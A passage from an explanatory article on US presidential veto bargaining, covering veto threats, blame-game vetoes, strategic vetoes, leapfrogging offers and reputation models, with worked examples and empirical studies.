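| 0.4 | 10% | Threatens a veto | Vetoes 1 | Signs 0.8 |
| −0.1 | 20% | Threatens a veto | Vetoes 1 | Vetoes 0.8 |

Without any talk, Congress passes a bill at 1, which has a 70 percent chance of becoming law. A bill at 0.8 would have an 80 percent chance, but that isn't enough to make up for the weaker bill. If the president threatens a veto, Congress can rule out that he agrees with it completely. The chance that he would sign is then 40 percent for a bill at 1 and 60 percent for a bill at 0.8, so Congress does better with 0.8.

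The president at 0.6 is bluffing. He prefers 1 to the status quo and would have signed it, but Congress cannot distinguish his threat from that of the president at 0.4, who would have vetoed it, so it has to respond to both in the same way. The bluff brings the outcome to within 0.2 of his ideal point instead of 0.4. If the president at 0.6 were more than four times as likely as the one at 0.4, sincere threats would be too rare for the bluff to work, and Congress would pass 1 despite the threat.

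The president at 0.4 gains nothing, because Congress offers exactly his limit. But Cameron and colleagues note of a similar example that, with a continuous range of types, some presidents would threaten sincerely and benefit. In this example, a president at 0.45 would veto a bill at 1 and be better off with 0.8 than with the status quo.

Matthews proved that talk can produce at most two different offers, Congress's ideal point and one compromise. Suppose a strong threat brought an offer of 0.4 and a milder one brought 0.6. Presidents who prefer 0.6 to 0.4 have ideal points above 0.5, and all of them would accept Congress's ideal point, 1. The only others who might make the milder threat are presidents who would veto both offers anyway. Congress should therefore respond to the milder threat by passing 1, so the threat fails. The same reasoning rules out any other pair of compromises, so a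 finely graded set of threats is worth no more to a president than a single crude one. Matthews also points out that only the compromise is ever vetoed, since a president who says he will sign Congress's favourite bill will do so.

There is always another equilibrium, in which Congress ignores whatever the president says. He might as well make threats at random then, which gives Congress good reason to ignore them. Talk can also leave a president worse off. Suppose Congress would pass 0.8 without talk, but with talk it passes 0.4 after a threat and 1 after a promise to sign. A president whose preferred policy is 0.75 would have been happy with 0.8, but he now has to choose between two worse outcomes, and he promises to sign 1.

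### What happened to threatened bills

If a veto threat binds the president, as in Ingberman and Yao's model, he should not sign a bill that falls short of his terms. If the threat only gives Congress information about him, he may well settle for part of what he asked for. Cameron and colleagues used this difference to compare the two models with the record of US presidents from 1945 to 1992.

They traced the histories of 443 bills, leaving out minor ones, and searched presidential papers, legislative histories and newspapers for veto threats. They counted both explicit threats and hints from the president or officials speaking for him, but not speculation by members of Congress. At least two people coded each bill independently, agreeing on 96 percent of judgements about threats and 91 percent about concessions. Presidents threatened to veto 106 of the bills. Congress made no concessions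 on 33 of these, made some on 63, and capitulated on 10.

| Response to the threat | President signed | Veto stood | Congress overrode veto | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | 0 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Some concessions | 27 | 29 | 7 | 63 |
| Capitulation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Presidents in the sample never signed a threatened bill if Congress had conceded nothing, and never vetoed one if Congress had capitulated.

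These counts can't be read as rates because the sample overrepresents vetoed bills. Vetoes are rare, so Cameron and colleagues included all 162 vetoed bills that met their criteria but only 281 of the 2,122 signed ones. Vetoed bills make up 37 percent of the sample but 7 percent of all eligible bills. After correcting for this, they estimate that presidents signed 53 percent of threatened bills after only partial concessions. The same correction implies that Congress made some concessions on about 90 percent of threatened bills, compared with 69 percent in the raw counts.

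The 53 percent is hard to reconcile with binding threats. The 29 vetoes that stood after partial concessions are too, because in Ingberman and Yao's model a president who has made a threat vetoes a bill only if Congress will override the veto. Cameron and colleagues calculate that the rate of coding errors would have to approach 58.5 percent to explain the signed bills. They conclude that Matthews's model fits the record better.

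The estimate is less precise than it looks. Seven of the 27 signed bills were ordinary legislation, and because the sample included so few signed bills of this kind, each of the seven stands for about 17 others. Together they account for roughly 70 percent of the weighted total. In some of the 27 cases, the president may also have kept his word by signing after a partial concession, because he had pledged less than the coding assumed. In 1995, for example, President Clinton threatened to veto a foreign aid bill if it passed "in its present form", which left him free to sign an amended version.

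Cameron and colleagues accept that binding threats exist. Their examples include Ronald Reagan's dare to supporters of tax increases to "make my day" and Clinton's vow to veto any health insurance bill without universal coverage. But they think such threats are rare, and say that a better model would explain when presidents make them, probably by including the voters who would punish a broken promise. They also tried to separate clear-cut threats from diffuse ones by the president's wording, but their coders could not reliably tell them apart.

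Matthews's model was also difficult to test. Congress may always ignore threats in that model, so almost any record could be made to fit it. Cameron and colleagues therefore assumed that threats work whenever they can, and that presidents make threats only when they can work. On these assumptions, the 33 threats that won no concession count against the model. In 18 of those cases Congress overrode the veto or came within ten votes of doing so, which suggests that it had written the bill with an override in mind and needed to concede little or nothing. Another five look like election-year confrontations, and the remaining ten fit neither pattern. The study covers only bills that passed, so it misses any threat that stopped a bill.

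According to Cameron and McCarty, Evans and Ng later also found strong support for Matthews's model in more extensive data on Clinton and George W. Bush, and signs that some threats were part of a contest over blame.

### Would Congress have given way anyway?

A rider is a provision that Congress attaches to another bill. Attaching one to a spending bill forces the president to accept it or hold up the money. Congress sometimes drops a rider because too few members want it, so it might have dropped a threatened rider even without the veto threat. To account for this, *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (Hassell and Kernell, 2016) compared hundreds of threatened and unthreatened riders on spending bills from 1985 to 2008. It found that threats brought the final legislation closer to what the president wanted.

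Veto threats had most of their effect in the Senate. Hassell and Kernell report in LSE's *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016) that threats had little or no effect in the House. In the Senate, a threat made it 15 percent more likely that the rider would be removed. It also made senators 14 percent more likely to filibuster, prolonging debate to block a vote, and 19 percent more likely to deadlock and leave the bill to negotiators from the two chambers.

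The models treat Congress as one person, so a threat can only work by changing what that person thinks the president will accept. In the Senate, the president has allies who can obstruct a bill, and they have more reason to do so if they expect him to back them with a veto. A threat may therefore help him even when the majority's leaders already know exactly what he wants.

Guenther and Kernell (2021), in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, extended the comparison to all bills that presidents threatened and Congress passed between 1985 and 2016. Congress dropped about half of the provisions that presidents threatened, a far larger share than it dropped of comparable unthreatened provisions. This is better evidence than a count of concessions, but presidents still choose what to threaten. The comparison overstates the effect of threats if presidents pick provisions that are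 already weak, and understates it if they pick the ones the majority most wants to keep.

In *Veto Rhetoric* (2024), Kernell argues that presidents have more bargaining power than the take-it-or-leave-it model allows. He says veto threats make Congress attend to the president's objections while it is still shaping the legislation. The threats in his data come from Statements of Administration Policy, the White House budget office's formal notices of the president's position on a bill. Kernell describes these threats as counter-offers because they propose provisions or wording that would allow the president to sign. A president can convey more this way than in Matthews's model, where all policies lie on one line and he can only say whether he objects. A real bill has many provisions, and he can tell Congress which ones matter.

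The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) counts 118 written threats against non-spending bills under Bush and 229 under Obama. Half of Bush's threats were against a particular part of a bill, while 92 percent of Obama's were against the whole bill. A threat against the whole bill leaves less room for a counter-offer.

The same figures suggest that presidents choose how firmly to commit themselves. Some statements said that the president would veto the bill, while others said only that his senior advisers would recommend a veto, which left him free to disagree with them and sign. Of the bills Congress passed despite a threat, the president vetoed 12 of the 17 he had threatened in his own name and 3 of the 36 threatened in his advisers' name. The firmer wording may have made it harder for him to sign, or he may have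 saved it for bills he was never going to sign. Either way, Congress had good reason to take it more seriously.

Presidents seem to bluff very little once Congress is about to vote. Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, looked at 86 fairly important and controversial bills that became law under divided government between 1987 and 2000. Only one passed with a veto threat still standing. Presidents signed many bills they had threatened to veto in the earlier study by Cameron and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible because that study counted threats made at any stage. A president can threaten a bill early, win a concession and drop the threat before the final vote, and nobody will find out if he would have signed the original bill anyway.

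A president may have to repeat a veto threat to stand by it. In *Try, Try Again*, a study of veto threats from 1985 to 2022, Lewallen (2025) argues that presidents lose some power when they have to go public repeatedly over the same bill.

### Vetoes staged for the voters

A veto threat does not help a president when Congress wants him to veto. Groseclose and McCarty modelled this situation as the "blame game". In the version that Cameron and McCarty present, Congress knows whether the president is moderate or extreme, but voters do not. Congress wants voters to think he is extreme, and he wants them to think he is moderate, a conflict that may well arise when opposing parties control the two branches. If he is moderate, Congress passes a bill that he will sign. If he is extreme, it passes one that he will veto, and voters learn from the veto that he is extreme.

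Suppose voters think there is a 75 percent chance that the president's ideal point is 0.4 and a 25 percent chance that it is 0.2, and their own ideal point is higher than both. On average they place him at 0.35, but he is at 0.2. Congress could pass 0.4, which he would sign, and gain 0.4. If it provokes a veto instead, the law stays the same, but voters see that he is 0.15 further from them than they thought. If Congress values each unit of that distance four times as much as a unit of policy gain, the veto is worth 0.6 to it, so it prefers the veto to the 0.4 it would gain from a deal.

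This example assumes that the president doesn't care how voters see him. If he cared as much as Congress does, he would accept a worse bill to avoid the embarrassment, and Congress would do better to take advantage of that. Cameron and McCarty therefore expect blame-game vetoes on issues where the president cares more about policy than Congress does. They also expect more in election years, and when the public thinks the president's views are close to its own, since a veto then does more damage.

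Gilmour tested how common such vetoes are by reading news reports from the time Congress passed each vetoed bill. If reporters already called the veto certain, Congress could hardly have misjudged the president. The study covers 78 vetoes from six Congresses under divided government, excluding vetoes of minor bills. Reporters had called 30 of them certain, and in another 17 cases the president had threatened a veto and showed no sign of wavering. Only 13 were in real doubt. Most of the others were vetoes of bills that had enough support for an override, and the remaining three came as a surprise.

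Congress sometimes expected a veto it did not want. Several of the bills that were certain to be vetoed in 1995 and 1996 were spending bills that the new Republican majority would have liked to enact. Gilmour thinks the majority may have overestimated its power. He classes 28 of the 78 vetoes as likely blame-game vetoes, on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and tax cuts, where a veto could embarrass the president. Cameron had found only five clear cases between 1945 and 1992. The difference may come partly from the periods they studied and partly from judgement, since Gilmour did the coding alone and had to decide which issues would hurt a president.

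### What a veto costs with the public

Voters can also affect what a president will accept. In the running example, if the lost popularity from a veto would lower the veto holder's payoff by 0.1, her limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and she ends up worse off than under the status quo. A pledge that would lower her payoff by 0.1 if she broke it would only bring the offer back to 0.8. If voters would instead reward a veto by 0.1, her limit is 0.7, and she gains 0.1 without making any pledge.

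Groseclose and McCarty estimated that a president's approval rating falls by about 2 percentage points after he vetoes a major bill. Rice and Kernell (2019), in *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs*, doubted that vetoes are so generally damaging. They collected 36 poll questions from 1947 to 2015 that asked whether the president should carry out his threat to veto a specific bill. On average, 39 percent of respondents favoured a veto and 48 percent opposed it. But support ranged from 10 percent, for vetoing a Democratic bill on prescription drugs in 1999, to 69 percent, for vetoing bills with riders that relaxed environmental rules in 1998.

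The opposition came mostly from people who were outside the president's party or already disapproved of him. On the fifteen questions that could be broken down by party, an average of 54 percent of the president's own party supported a veto, compared with 43 percent of independents and 29 percent of the opposing party. Among people who approved of the president's performance, Rice and Kernell estimate the likelihood of backing a veto at 65 percent for members of his party, 53 percent for independents and 38 percent for the opposing party. The estimates for people who disapproved were 11 to 13 points lower in each group.

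An approval rating can fall only if people who approved of the president change their minds, so opposition from those who already disapproved does him little harm. This makes Rice and Kernell's case plausible, but their polls were about vetoes that had not happened yet, so they cannot show how opinion moved afterwards. The polls also don't rule out an average loss of 2 points, which could come from a small number of supporters. The estimates by party and approval use polls from only two presidencies, Clinton's and George W. Bush's.

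Support for a veto also depends on which party wrote the bill. In 1999 Gallup asked some people about a Republican tax cut of $800 billion and others about a Democratic one of $300 billion. Among Democrats, 51 percent wanted Clinton to veto the Republican bill, and 26 percent wanted him to veto the Democratic one. The comparison is imperfect because the amounts differed, but a president who vetoes his own party's bill probably cannot count on his usual supporters.

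Surveys about the veto in general give mixed results. Rice and Kernell cite work by Reeves and Rogowski in which more people opposed than supported presidents blocking bills that both chambers had passed. *Public Attitudes toward Presidential Veto Powers* (Sievert and Williamson, 2018) found majority support for the power, and views again depended on party and on approval of the president and Congress. People may care more about the bill than about the veto power itself. *By All Means* (Reeves, Seo and colleagues, 2016) found in six survey experiments that support for using the veto rose substantially when more of the public shared the president's position.

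Congress also takes a risk when it sets out to provoke a veto. In a survey experiment, Williamson and Sievert (2024, *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*) found that a veto made some people think less of the president, but that passing a bill Congress knew he would veto could also backfire on Congress.

Rice and Kernell could trace the outcomes of 20 of the threatened bills in their polls. Presidents vetoed ten of them, seven others died in Congress, and three became law. Average public support for a veto did not differ significantly among the three groups, but with so few bills, only a large difference would have been significant.

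## Rejecting an offer to get a better one on the same question

A president gives up nothing by threatening a veto, so Congress may dismiss the threat. An actual veto is more convincing, because a president who prefers the bill to the status quo gives something up by rejecting it. When Barack Obama vetoed H.R. 1777 in 2016, he told Congress that he would sign the bill if it came back with his concerns addressed. Ali and colleagues use his message to introduce the problem of repeated offers. If Obama liked the bill less than the status quo, he had reason to veto it whatever Congress did next. But a president may also veto a bill he likes better than the status quo, hoping that Congress will take him for a tougher type and return with a better bill. This strategic veto can work only if Congress cannot tell it from a veto by a president who prefers the status quo.

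### The risk that talks end

Cameron and McCarty give a two-round example. The status quo is 0 and Congress's ideal point is 1. The president is either moderate, with an ideal point of 0.6, or extreme, with an ideal point of 0.25. An extreme president signs nothing above 0.5, while a moderate one would rather sign a bill at 1 than keep the status quo. If Congress had only one try, it would pass a bill at 1 when it thought the president was probably moderate and at 0.5 when it thought he was probably extreme. In the two-round version, Congress can pass a second bill after a veto, unless talks break down first.

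Congress might pass 1 and then come down to 0.5 if the president vetoes it. A moderate president who signs 1 gains 0.2 over the status quo, because he ends up 0.4 from his ideal point instead of 0.6. If he vetoes it and Congress returns with 0.5, he ends up only 0.1 away and gains 0.5. If a veto ends the talks with probability ρ, vetoing gains him 0.5(1 − ρ) on average, so he signs 1 only if ρ is at least 0.6.

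When the risk is that high, only extremists veto, so Congress can safely lower its offer after a veto. This lets it open with a tougher offer. With ρ at 0.6, it opens with 1 as long as the chance of an extremist is no more than 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent when it can make only one offer. A second round can therefore hurt a moderate. If the chance of an extremist is 60 percent, he would get 0.5 with one round but gets 1 with two.

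When the risk is lower, moderates veto some of the time. If they always did, Congress would learn nothing from a veto and would have no reason to concede. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and Congress thinks that one president in ten is extreme. In equilibrium it passes 1, and a moderate vetoes it one time in nine. Half of the presidents who veto are then extreme, which makes Congress indifferent between passing 1 again and conceding by passing 0.5. It concedes one time in six, which makes a veto worth as much to a moderate as signing, so on average he gains nothing by vetoing.

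A moderate does better when Congress finds it worthwhile to remove his temptation to veto. Suppose ρ is still 0.2 but the chance of an extremist is 40 percent. Congress would pass 1 if it had only one try, but with two it does best to offer 0.8 first and 0.5 after a veto. Signing 0.8 is worth 0.4 to a moderate, exactly what he could expect from vetoing, so he signs. He gains twice as much as he would from a single offer, without vetoing anything.

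The tactic should therefore suit important bills best. Cameron reports that a veto generally kills a less important bill, probably because floor time in Congress is scarce, while the most consequential bills often return. His model implies that important bills should draw more vetoes, and more second vetoes, than minor ones. Vetoes of important bills should also become rarer at the end of a session, when a veto can no longer bring a better bill. Under divided government, presidents vetoed as many as 20 percent of very important enactments between 1945 and 1992, about ten times the rate for all enactments. That fits the model, although the parties are also likely to disagree most about important bills.

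### Concessions after a veto

Cameron (2000), in *Testing the Models*, reports that legislative histories often show concessions in the bills that followed a veto, though some of the histories are hard to interpret. Wikisum's *Cameron*, unsigned student notes on his book, puts the share of repassed bills with some concession at 80 percent, but the notes carry a warning not to rely on them. Cameron built his model to explain these concessions, so their frequency cannot also test it. He looked for separate evidence in roll-call votes. If a revised bill wins over legislators who are closer to the president, it has probably moved towards him. Cameron worked out how far a bill had moved, and in which direction, by combining the votes on the original and revised bills with estimates of what each legislator wanted. The results confirmed that concessions are an important part of veto bargaining.

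A concession after a veto does not prove that the veto changed what Congress believed about the president. Gilmour suggests that Congress may first pass an uncompromising bill to provoke a veto in front of the voters, then pass a weaker one that the president will sign, so that it gets both a campaign issue and a law. He looked at twelve cases, from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's, in which a president vetoed two bills on very similar subjects. In seven, both vetoes were predictable when Congress passed the bills, and he thinks six of these were plausibly staged for the public. In four others, at least one veto was in some doubt, and in the last, the president had supported the first bill before vetoing it.

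Gilmour thinks the bargaining model explains only a few cases, including the housing bills of 1959. The Eisenhower administration never clearly threatened a veto. Congress began with as strong a bill as it could, scaled it back after each of two vetoes, and the third version became law.

Gilmour also doubts that presidents can hide what they want the way a car buyer can. They state their positions in speeches and press conferences, and changing them would offend their supporters. This is a serious objection, since a strategic veto is useless against a Congress that already knows the president's limit. But his twelve cases leave out every bill that a president vetoed once and then signed in a better form, as should happen when a single veto is enough. Cameron's evidence shows that better bills often follow vetoes, but it is uncertain how often this is because Congress has revised its view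 of the president.

### A proposer who cannot stop conceding

In the two-round example, Congress can stand firm on its second offer because there will not be a third. A proposer who can always make another offer cannot commit to standing firm in this way. The economist Ronald Coase described the problem in 1972 for a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer is willing to pay. The seller would like to start with a high price and cut it later for those who have not bought. But patient buyers, including those who would have paid the high price, expect the cut and wait for it. The seller ends up charging little more than the least that any buyer would pay.

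The same thing can happen to a proposer facing a veto. Suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal point is 1, and the veto holder is either extreme, with an ideal point of 0.4, or moderate, with an ideal point of 0.7. He thinks she is moderate with 80 percent probability. An extremist accepts anything up to 0.8. A moderate would accept 1 if she expected nothing better. He would like to get 1 from a moderate and 0.8 from an extremist.

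If the proposer offers 1 and only moderate veto holders accept, he learns from a rejection that the veto holder is extreme, and he then has good reason to offer 0.8. A moderate can foresee this. An outcome of 0.8 is only 0.1 from her ideal point, compared with 0.3 for an outcome of 1, so if she is patient, she rejects 1 too. Ali and colleagues show that if his offers only come down, a very patient proposer does no better than he would by offering 0.8 at the start.

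The proposer can lose much more when the veto holder could be one of many types. Suppose her ideal point could be anywhere from 0 to 1. He starts near 1 and comes down in small, quick steps. She waits until the offer is close to her ideal point, then accepts. As delay does less harm, she gets almost exactly what she wants, wherever her ideal point lies, so she in effect chooses the outcome even though he makes every offer.

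### Leapfrogging

Ali and colleagues found that the proposer can avoid this problem with a strategy they call leapfrogging. He begins with an offer that only the tougher type will accept. In the example with ideal points of 0.4 and 0.7, this first offer is slightly less than 0.4.

An extremist accepts the offer, because it is almost exactly what she wants. If she refused, he would conclude that she was moderate and offer 1 from then on, leaving her with the status quo. A moderate rejects it. Her ideal point is 0.7, so she likes 0.4 and 1 equally, and she would rather wait one round for 1 than accept an offer a little below 0.4. If a round's delay reduces her gain by 1 percent, for example, she is just willing to wait when offered 0.396.

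Once she has rejected it, he knows that she is moderate and offers 1. In the Coase argument he could not keep offering 1, because he would later want to make a deal with an extremist. Here an extremist would already have accepted, so the proposer has no reason to lower his offer, and a moderate has no better offer to wait for. A seller can't do this, because every buyer prefers a lower price, so the buyers willing to pay most would also accept a low opening price.

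With a patient veto holder, leapfrogging earns the proposer about 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88. With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, he earns at most 0.8, either by proposing 0.8, which both types accept, or by proposing 1, which only a moderate accepts. The table shows each side's gain over the status quo, ignoring the small loss from delay.

| What the proposer does | Extremist's gain | Moderate's gain | Proposer's average gain |
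|---|---|---|---|
| Knows her type and offers 0.8 or 1 accordingly | 0 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Offers 0.8 to both types | 0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Leapfrogs with 0.4, then 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.88 |

An extremist gains most from leapfrogging, since she gets her ideal point instead of her limit. A moderate loses the 0.2 that she would have gained by passing for an extremist, and does no better than if the proposer had known her type from the start. The veto holder is four times as likely to be a moderate as an extremist, so her average gain falls from 0.48 to 0.4.

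A rejection can strengthen or weaken a veto holder's position. If she turns down a demanding offer, the proposer may conclude that she is tougher than he thought. But if she turns down a mild one, he may conclude that she wants more change than he thought, and ask for more.

In this example, leapfrogging is better for the proposer than offering 0.8 to both types only if the chance that the veto holder is moderate is above two-thirds. If that chance is above about 81 percent, he is too tempted to try for 1 at once, and in the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues construct he leapfrogs only later, if at all. In the model, an accepted proposal is also final. If he could reopen the question, the veto holder would have to consider how he might use what he had learned from her acceptance.

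With a continuous range of types, the same situation can have one equilibrium in which the proposer keeps conceding and another in which he leapfrogs. Which one occurs depends on what the two sides expect of each other, which Ali and colleagues interpret as norms. Under a norm that favours the veto holder, the proposer can be worse off than if he could make only one offer. They also warn researchers against assuming, as Cameron and McCarty did, that successive offers are always concessions. The concessions that Cameron found look more like gradual retreat than leapfrogging, but he was not looking for offers that became tougher after a veto.

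The result may also change when a group holds the veto. Ali and colleagues show that a committee deciding by majority can behave like a single veto holder, its median member, if the members know each other's ideal points and the proposer sees only whether his offer passes. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) studies voters who each have private information. If at least two of them must approve, the proposer may be able to take the entire gain from the voter whose support is decisive, provided everyone is very patient and the information is very precise. A higher voting threshold may help him stand firm by leaving him fewer revised proposals that he could credibly make.

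### Offering a menu

A proposer who is unsure what the veto holder will accept can offer her several options at once, rather than one after another, and let her choose one or reject them all. In the leapfrogging example, a menu of 1 and slightly less than 0.4 would sort the two types in a single step. Kartik and colleagues point out that such menus are common. A search committee may put forward several candidates, and a bill that authorises spending up to a limit lets the executive choose any amount below it.

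They found that under some conditions the proposer's best menu is everything between the status quo and his own ideal point, from which the veto holder picks what she likes best. One sufficient condition is that the veto holder's possible ideal points are more likely the nearer they are to the status quo rather than to his ideal point.

Suppose her ideal point, v, lies between 0 and 1 with density 2(1 − v), so low values are the most likely. If he can make only one offer, his best choice is 2/3. She vetoes it whenever her ideal point is below 1/3, which happens 56 percent of the time, and his average gain is about 0.30. If he offers the full menu, she always picks her ideal point and never vetoes, so his average gain is her average ideal point, about 0.33. Both sides do better on average than with the single offer.

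He might try to improve on this by removing everything below 0.2 from the menu. A veto holder with an ideal point between 0.1 and 0.2 would then take 0.2, which gains him about 0.05 on average. But one with an ideal point below 0.1 would reject the whole menu, which loses him about 0.05 on average. Since she is more likely to be in the lower group, he is better off leaving the menu as it was.

When the veto holder's ideal point is more likely to be high, a veto is less of a danger, and the proposer may do best to offer only his own ideal point. In intermediate cases, he offers a range that starts somewhere above the status quo. Kartik and colleagues find that he makes this range wider if he is more averse to risk and narrower if the veto holder is more likely to share his views, since he is then less worried that she will reject the offer.

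The best menu also indicates what the proposer can achieve with repeated offers. By retreating in small steps, he gives the veto holder nearly the same choice as the full menu would. If the full menu is his best option, he loses nothing by being unable to stop conceding. If he would rather offer only the range from 0.5 to 1, Ali and colleagues show that a patient proposer can get close to that result by leapfrogging. He first offers to settle on the status quo for good, which a veto holder with an ideal point between 0 and 0.25 accepts. He then comes down from 1 and stops at 0.5. A veto holder with an ideal point above 0.5 still gets roughly what she wants, but one with an ideal point below 0.25 gains nothing.

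The veto holder makes these gains because the proposer doesn't know her ideal point. If it is 0.3, she would choose 0.3 from the full menu. If he knew her ideal point, he would offer 0.6, the limit of what she would accept, and as Primo showed, rejecting it would not help her. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that when a proposer always wants to move further from the status quo, nothing is worse for any veto holder than the proposer knowing her type. She therefore has reason to keep her limit private, and to consider what her decisions on other questions may reveal about it.

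## Building a reputation for rejection across many decisions

A veto holder who faces the same proposer on one question after another reveals something about her limit each time she accepts or rejects an offer. McCarty's *Presidential Reputation and the Veto* (1997) models how a president can use this. In the model, a vetoed bill does not come back, and the president gains only because Congress makes him a better offer on the next question. This differs from a strategic veto within one negotiation, which is meant to bring back a better version of the same bill.

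### Two questions

Cameron and McCarty describe the model in which Congress makes the president one take-it-or-leave-it offer on each of two questions. The president's ideal point is the same on both, but Congress doesn't know what it is.

Suppose the status quo is 0 on both questions and Congress's ideal point is 1. The president is either moderate, with an ideal point of 0.4, or extreme, with an ideal point of 0.25. If there were only one question, a moderate would accept anything up to 0.8 and an extremist anything up to 0.5. The second question is the last, so Congress treats it as if it were the only one. It proposes 0.5 if it thinks the chance of an extremist is above 37.5 percent, and 0.8 otherwise. A moderate gains 0.3 from an offer of 0.5 and nothing from an offer of 0.8.

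Suppose Congress would take a veto on the first question as proof that the president is extreme. A moderate who vetoes gains nothing on that question and 0.3 on the second, which is worth 0.15 to him if he counts the second question half as much as the first. Signing a bill at, say, 0.7 would gain him 0.1 now but show that he is moderate, so he would gain nothing later. He will therefore sign the first bill only if it gains him at least 0.15, which lowers the highest bill he will accept from 0.8 to 0.65, although his preferences are the same.

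Congress can see this too. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the president is extreme, and it gives the second question half as much weight as the first.

| First offer | A moderate's response | Second offer | Congress's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Signs | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 0.65 | Signs | 0.8 after a signature, 0.5 after a veto | 0.89 |
| Just under 0.8 | Vetoes 42% of the time | 0.8, or occasionally 0.5 after a veto | 0.69 |

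Congress does best to open with 0.65. A moderate signs it, and Congress then asks for 0.8 on the second question. The moderate gains 0.15 without vetoing anything, because Congress conceded early to remove his reason to veto. An extremist vetoes 0.65 and signs 0.5, and gains nothing from either.

McCarty also considers how a legislature might limit this tactic. In the example, Congress could put both questions into one bill, so that no later offer depends on the president's answer. It could then ask for 0.8 on both and gain 0.96 on average.

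A reputation is worth less when fewer questions remain on which to use it. If the later questions together count as much as the present one, a moderate signs nothing above 0.5. If they count a fifth as much, his limit is 0.74, and on the last question it returns to 0.8. McCarty therefore expected a "honeymoon", in which Congress accommodates a new president and becomes less accommodating as his term runs out. The effect requires a wide enough gap between the two sides. If Congress's ideal point were 0.45, either type of president would sign a bill set there, and a moderate would have no reason to pretend. McCarty so expected little or no honeymoon when one party controls both branches.

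### Do presidents get a honeymoon?

McCarty tested the prediction with presidential support scores, which track how often Congress votes the way the president wants. Cameron and McCarty report that the scores fell over time under divided government but not under unified government. The model implies this pattern, which counts against the simpler idea that goodwill towards any new president wears off. But the scores record only who won each vote and leave out what was in the bill. They could also have fallen because Congress started voting on more contentious subjects.

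McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, came closer to measuring the content. They took 5,090 successful proposals in Congress between 1961 and 1986, including amendments, and used estimates from roll-call votes to place each one on a line from liberal to conservative. They placed each president on the same line by treating his public positions on bills as votes. They then used a statistical model to separate proposals on which Congress seemed constrained by the veto from those on which it seemed free to do as it liked.

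When the veto constrained Congress, proposals moved further from the president the longer he had been in office. The squared distance between the proposals and the president grew by 0.0049 a month (standard error 0.0012), or about 0.24 over a four-year term. The average squared distance across all proposals was 0.93. When the veto did not constrain Congress, time in office made no significant difference.

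McCarty and Poole called these results "somewhat mixed". The lack of a honeymoon on the other proposals is largely consistent with the theory, since a reputation for vetoing is useless where Congress does not need to worry about a veto. The bigger problem is that the model classified only 156 proposals, about 3 percent, as constrained. A cruder method classified 778 as constrained and found a smaller but still statistically significant honeymoon. The honeymoon effect, if real, may therefore not apply to much legislation.

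Popularity is an alternative explanation, because presidents often start their terms with high approval ratings. McCarty and Poole could not separate the effects of approval and time in office in a single analysis because the two were too closely related. When they used approval instead of time, they found the opposite of what the popularity explanation predicts: in the constrained group, proposals were further from the president's position when he was more popular.

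### A reputation for carrying out threats

In McCarty's model, Congress tries to learn what policies the president likes. Jarvis (2016), in *The Bait and Switch*, argues that Congress's beliefs about how willing the president is to use the veto also matter. Two presidents with identical views on a housing bill may differ in how readily they would veto it.

Jarvis's main example is Dwight Eisenhower, who failed to carry out a veto threat in 1958. Congress then revived proposals that earlier threats had killed, and paid less attention to his views on new ones. He had to veto several bills to restore his credibility. Franklin Roosevelt reportedly sometimes asked his aides for "something I can veto" as a reminder to Congress. George W. Bush, by some counts, made about 140 threats before mid-2006 without vetoing a bill. Congress removed many of the provisions he objected to, but as early as 2002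 some members said they no longer took his threats seriously.

These cases suggest that a president can lose a reputation faster than he can rebuild it. They don't show how much he loses on policy as a result, since Congress might have pressed Eisenhower harder after 1958 anyway. Completely empty threats also seem uncommon. Jarvis finds that Clinton signed only 2 of 54 threatened bills without a significant concession, and puts the average for presidents at 8 percent of threats.

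### Why a small doubt can be enough

The proposer in McCarty's example thought it quite possible that the president was extreme. In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a much smaller probability can have a large effect when there are many decisions. Their standard example is a chain store with branches in many towns, where a local rival in each town decides whether to open. Fighting a rival costs the chain more than sharing the market, but it may discourage rivals in other towns from opening.

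The same reasoning applies to a veto holder who faces twenty questions in turn, each with a different proposer. Every proposer knows her earlier answers and cares only about his own question. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each can make either a mild offer of 0.5 or a tough offer of 0.7. The status quo and the two types are the same as before, so a moderate gains 0.3 from accepting the mild offer and 0.1 from accepting the tough one. An extremist accepts the mild offer and rejects the tough one.

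If everyone knows that the veto holder is moderate, the last proposer offers 0.7 and she accepts. Rejecting 0.7 on the nineteenth question would not change that, so she accepts there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier question, so all twenty proposers offer 0.7.

Now suppose there is one chance in a hundred that she is extreme. The reasoning again starts from the end:

- The last proposer gains more on average from 0.7 than from 0.5 if the chance of a rejection is below two-sevenths, or about 29 percent.
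- On the nineteenth question, a moderate who is offered 0.7 has a reason to reject it some of the time, because this makes the last proposer more cautious. The nineteenth proposer allows for this, and risks 0.7 only if he thinks the chance that she is extreme is below two-sevenths of two-sevenths, or about 8 percent.
- Each additional question multiplies the threshold by two-sevenths again. It is about 2.3 percent with three questions left and 0.7 percent with four.

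With a 1 percent doubt, nobody risks 0.7 while four or more questions remain, so the first seventeen proposers all offer 0.5. Each is 99 percent sure that the veto holder would prefer 0.7 to the status quo, but even a moderate would reject 0.7 at that stage to protect her reputation. She never has to reject it, since nobody offers it that early. If the doubt were ten times smaller, she would be exposed to an offer of 0.7 on only the last five questions instead of the last three.

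A reputation for rejection should be more durable for a body such as the European Parliament than for a president, because a president's last decision comes at a fairly predictable time, while the Parliament has no foreseeable last decision.

### What a patient veto holder can count on

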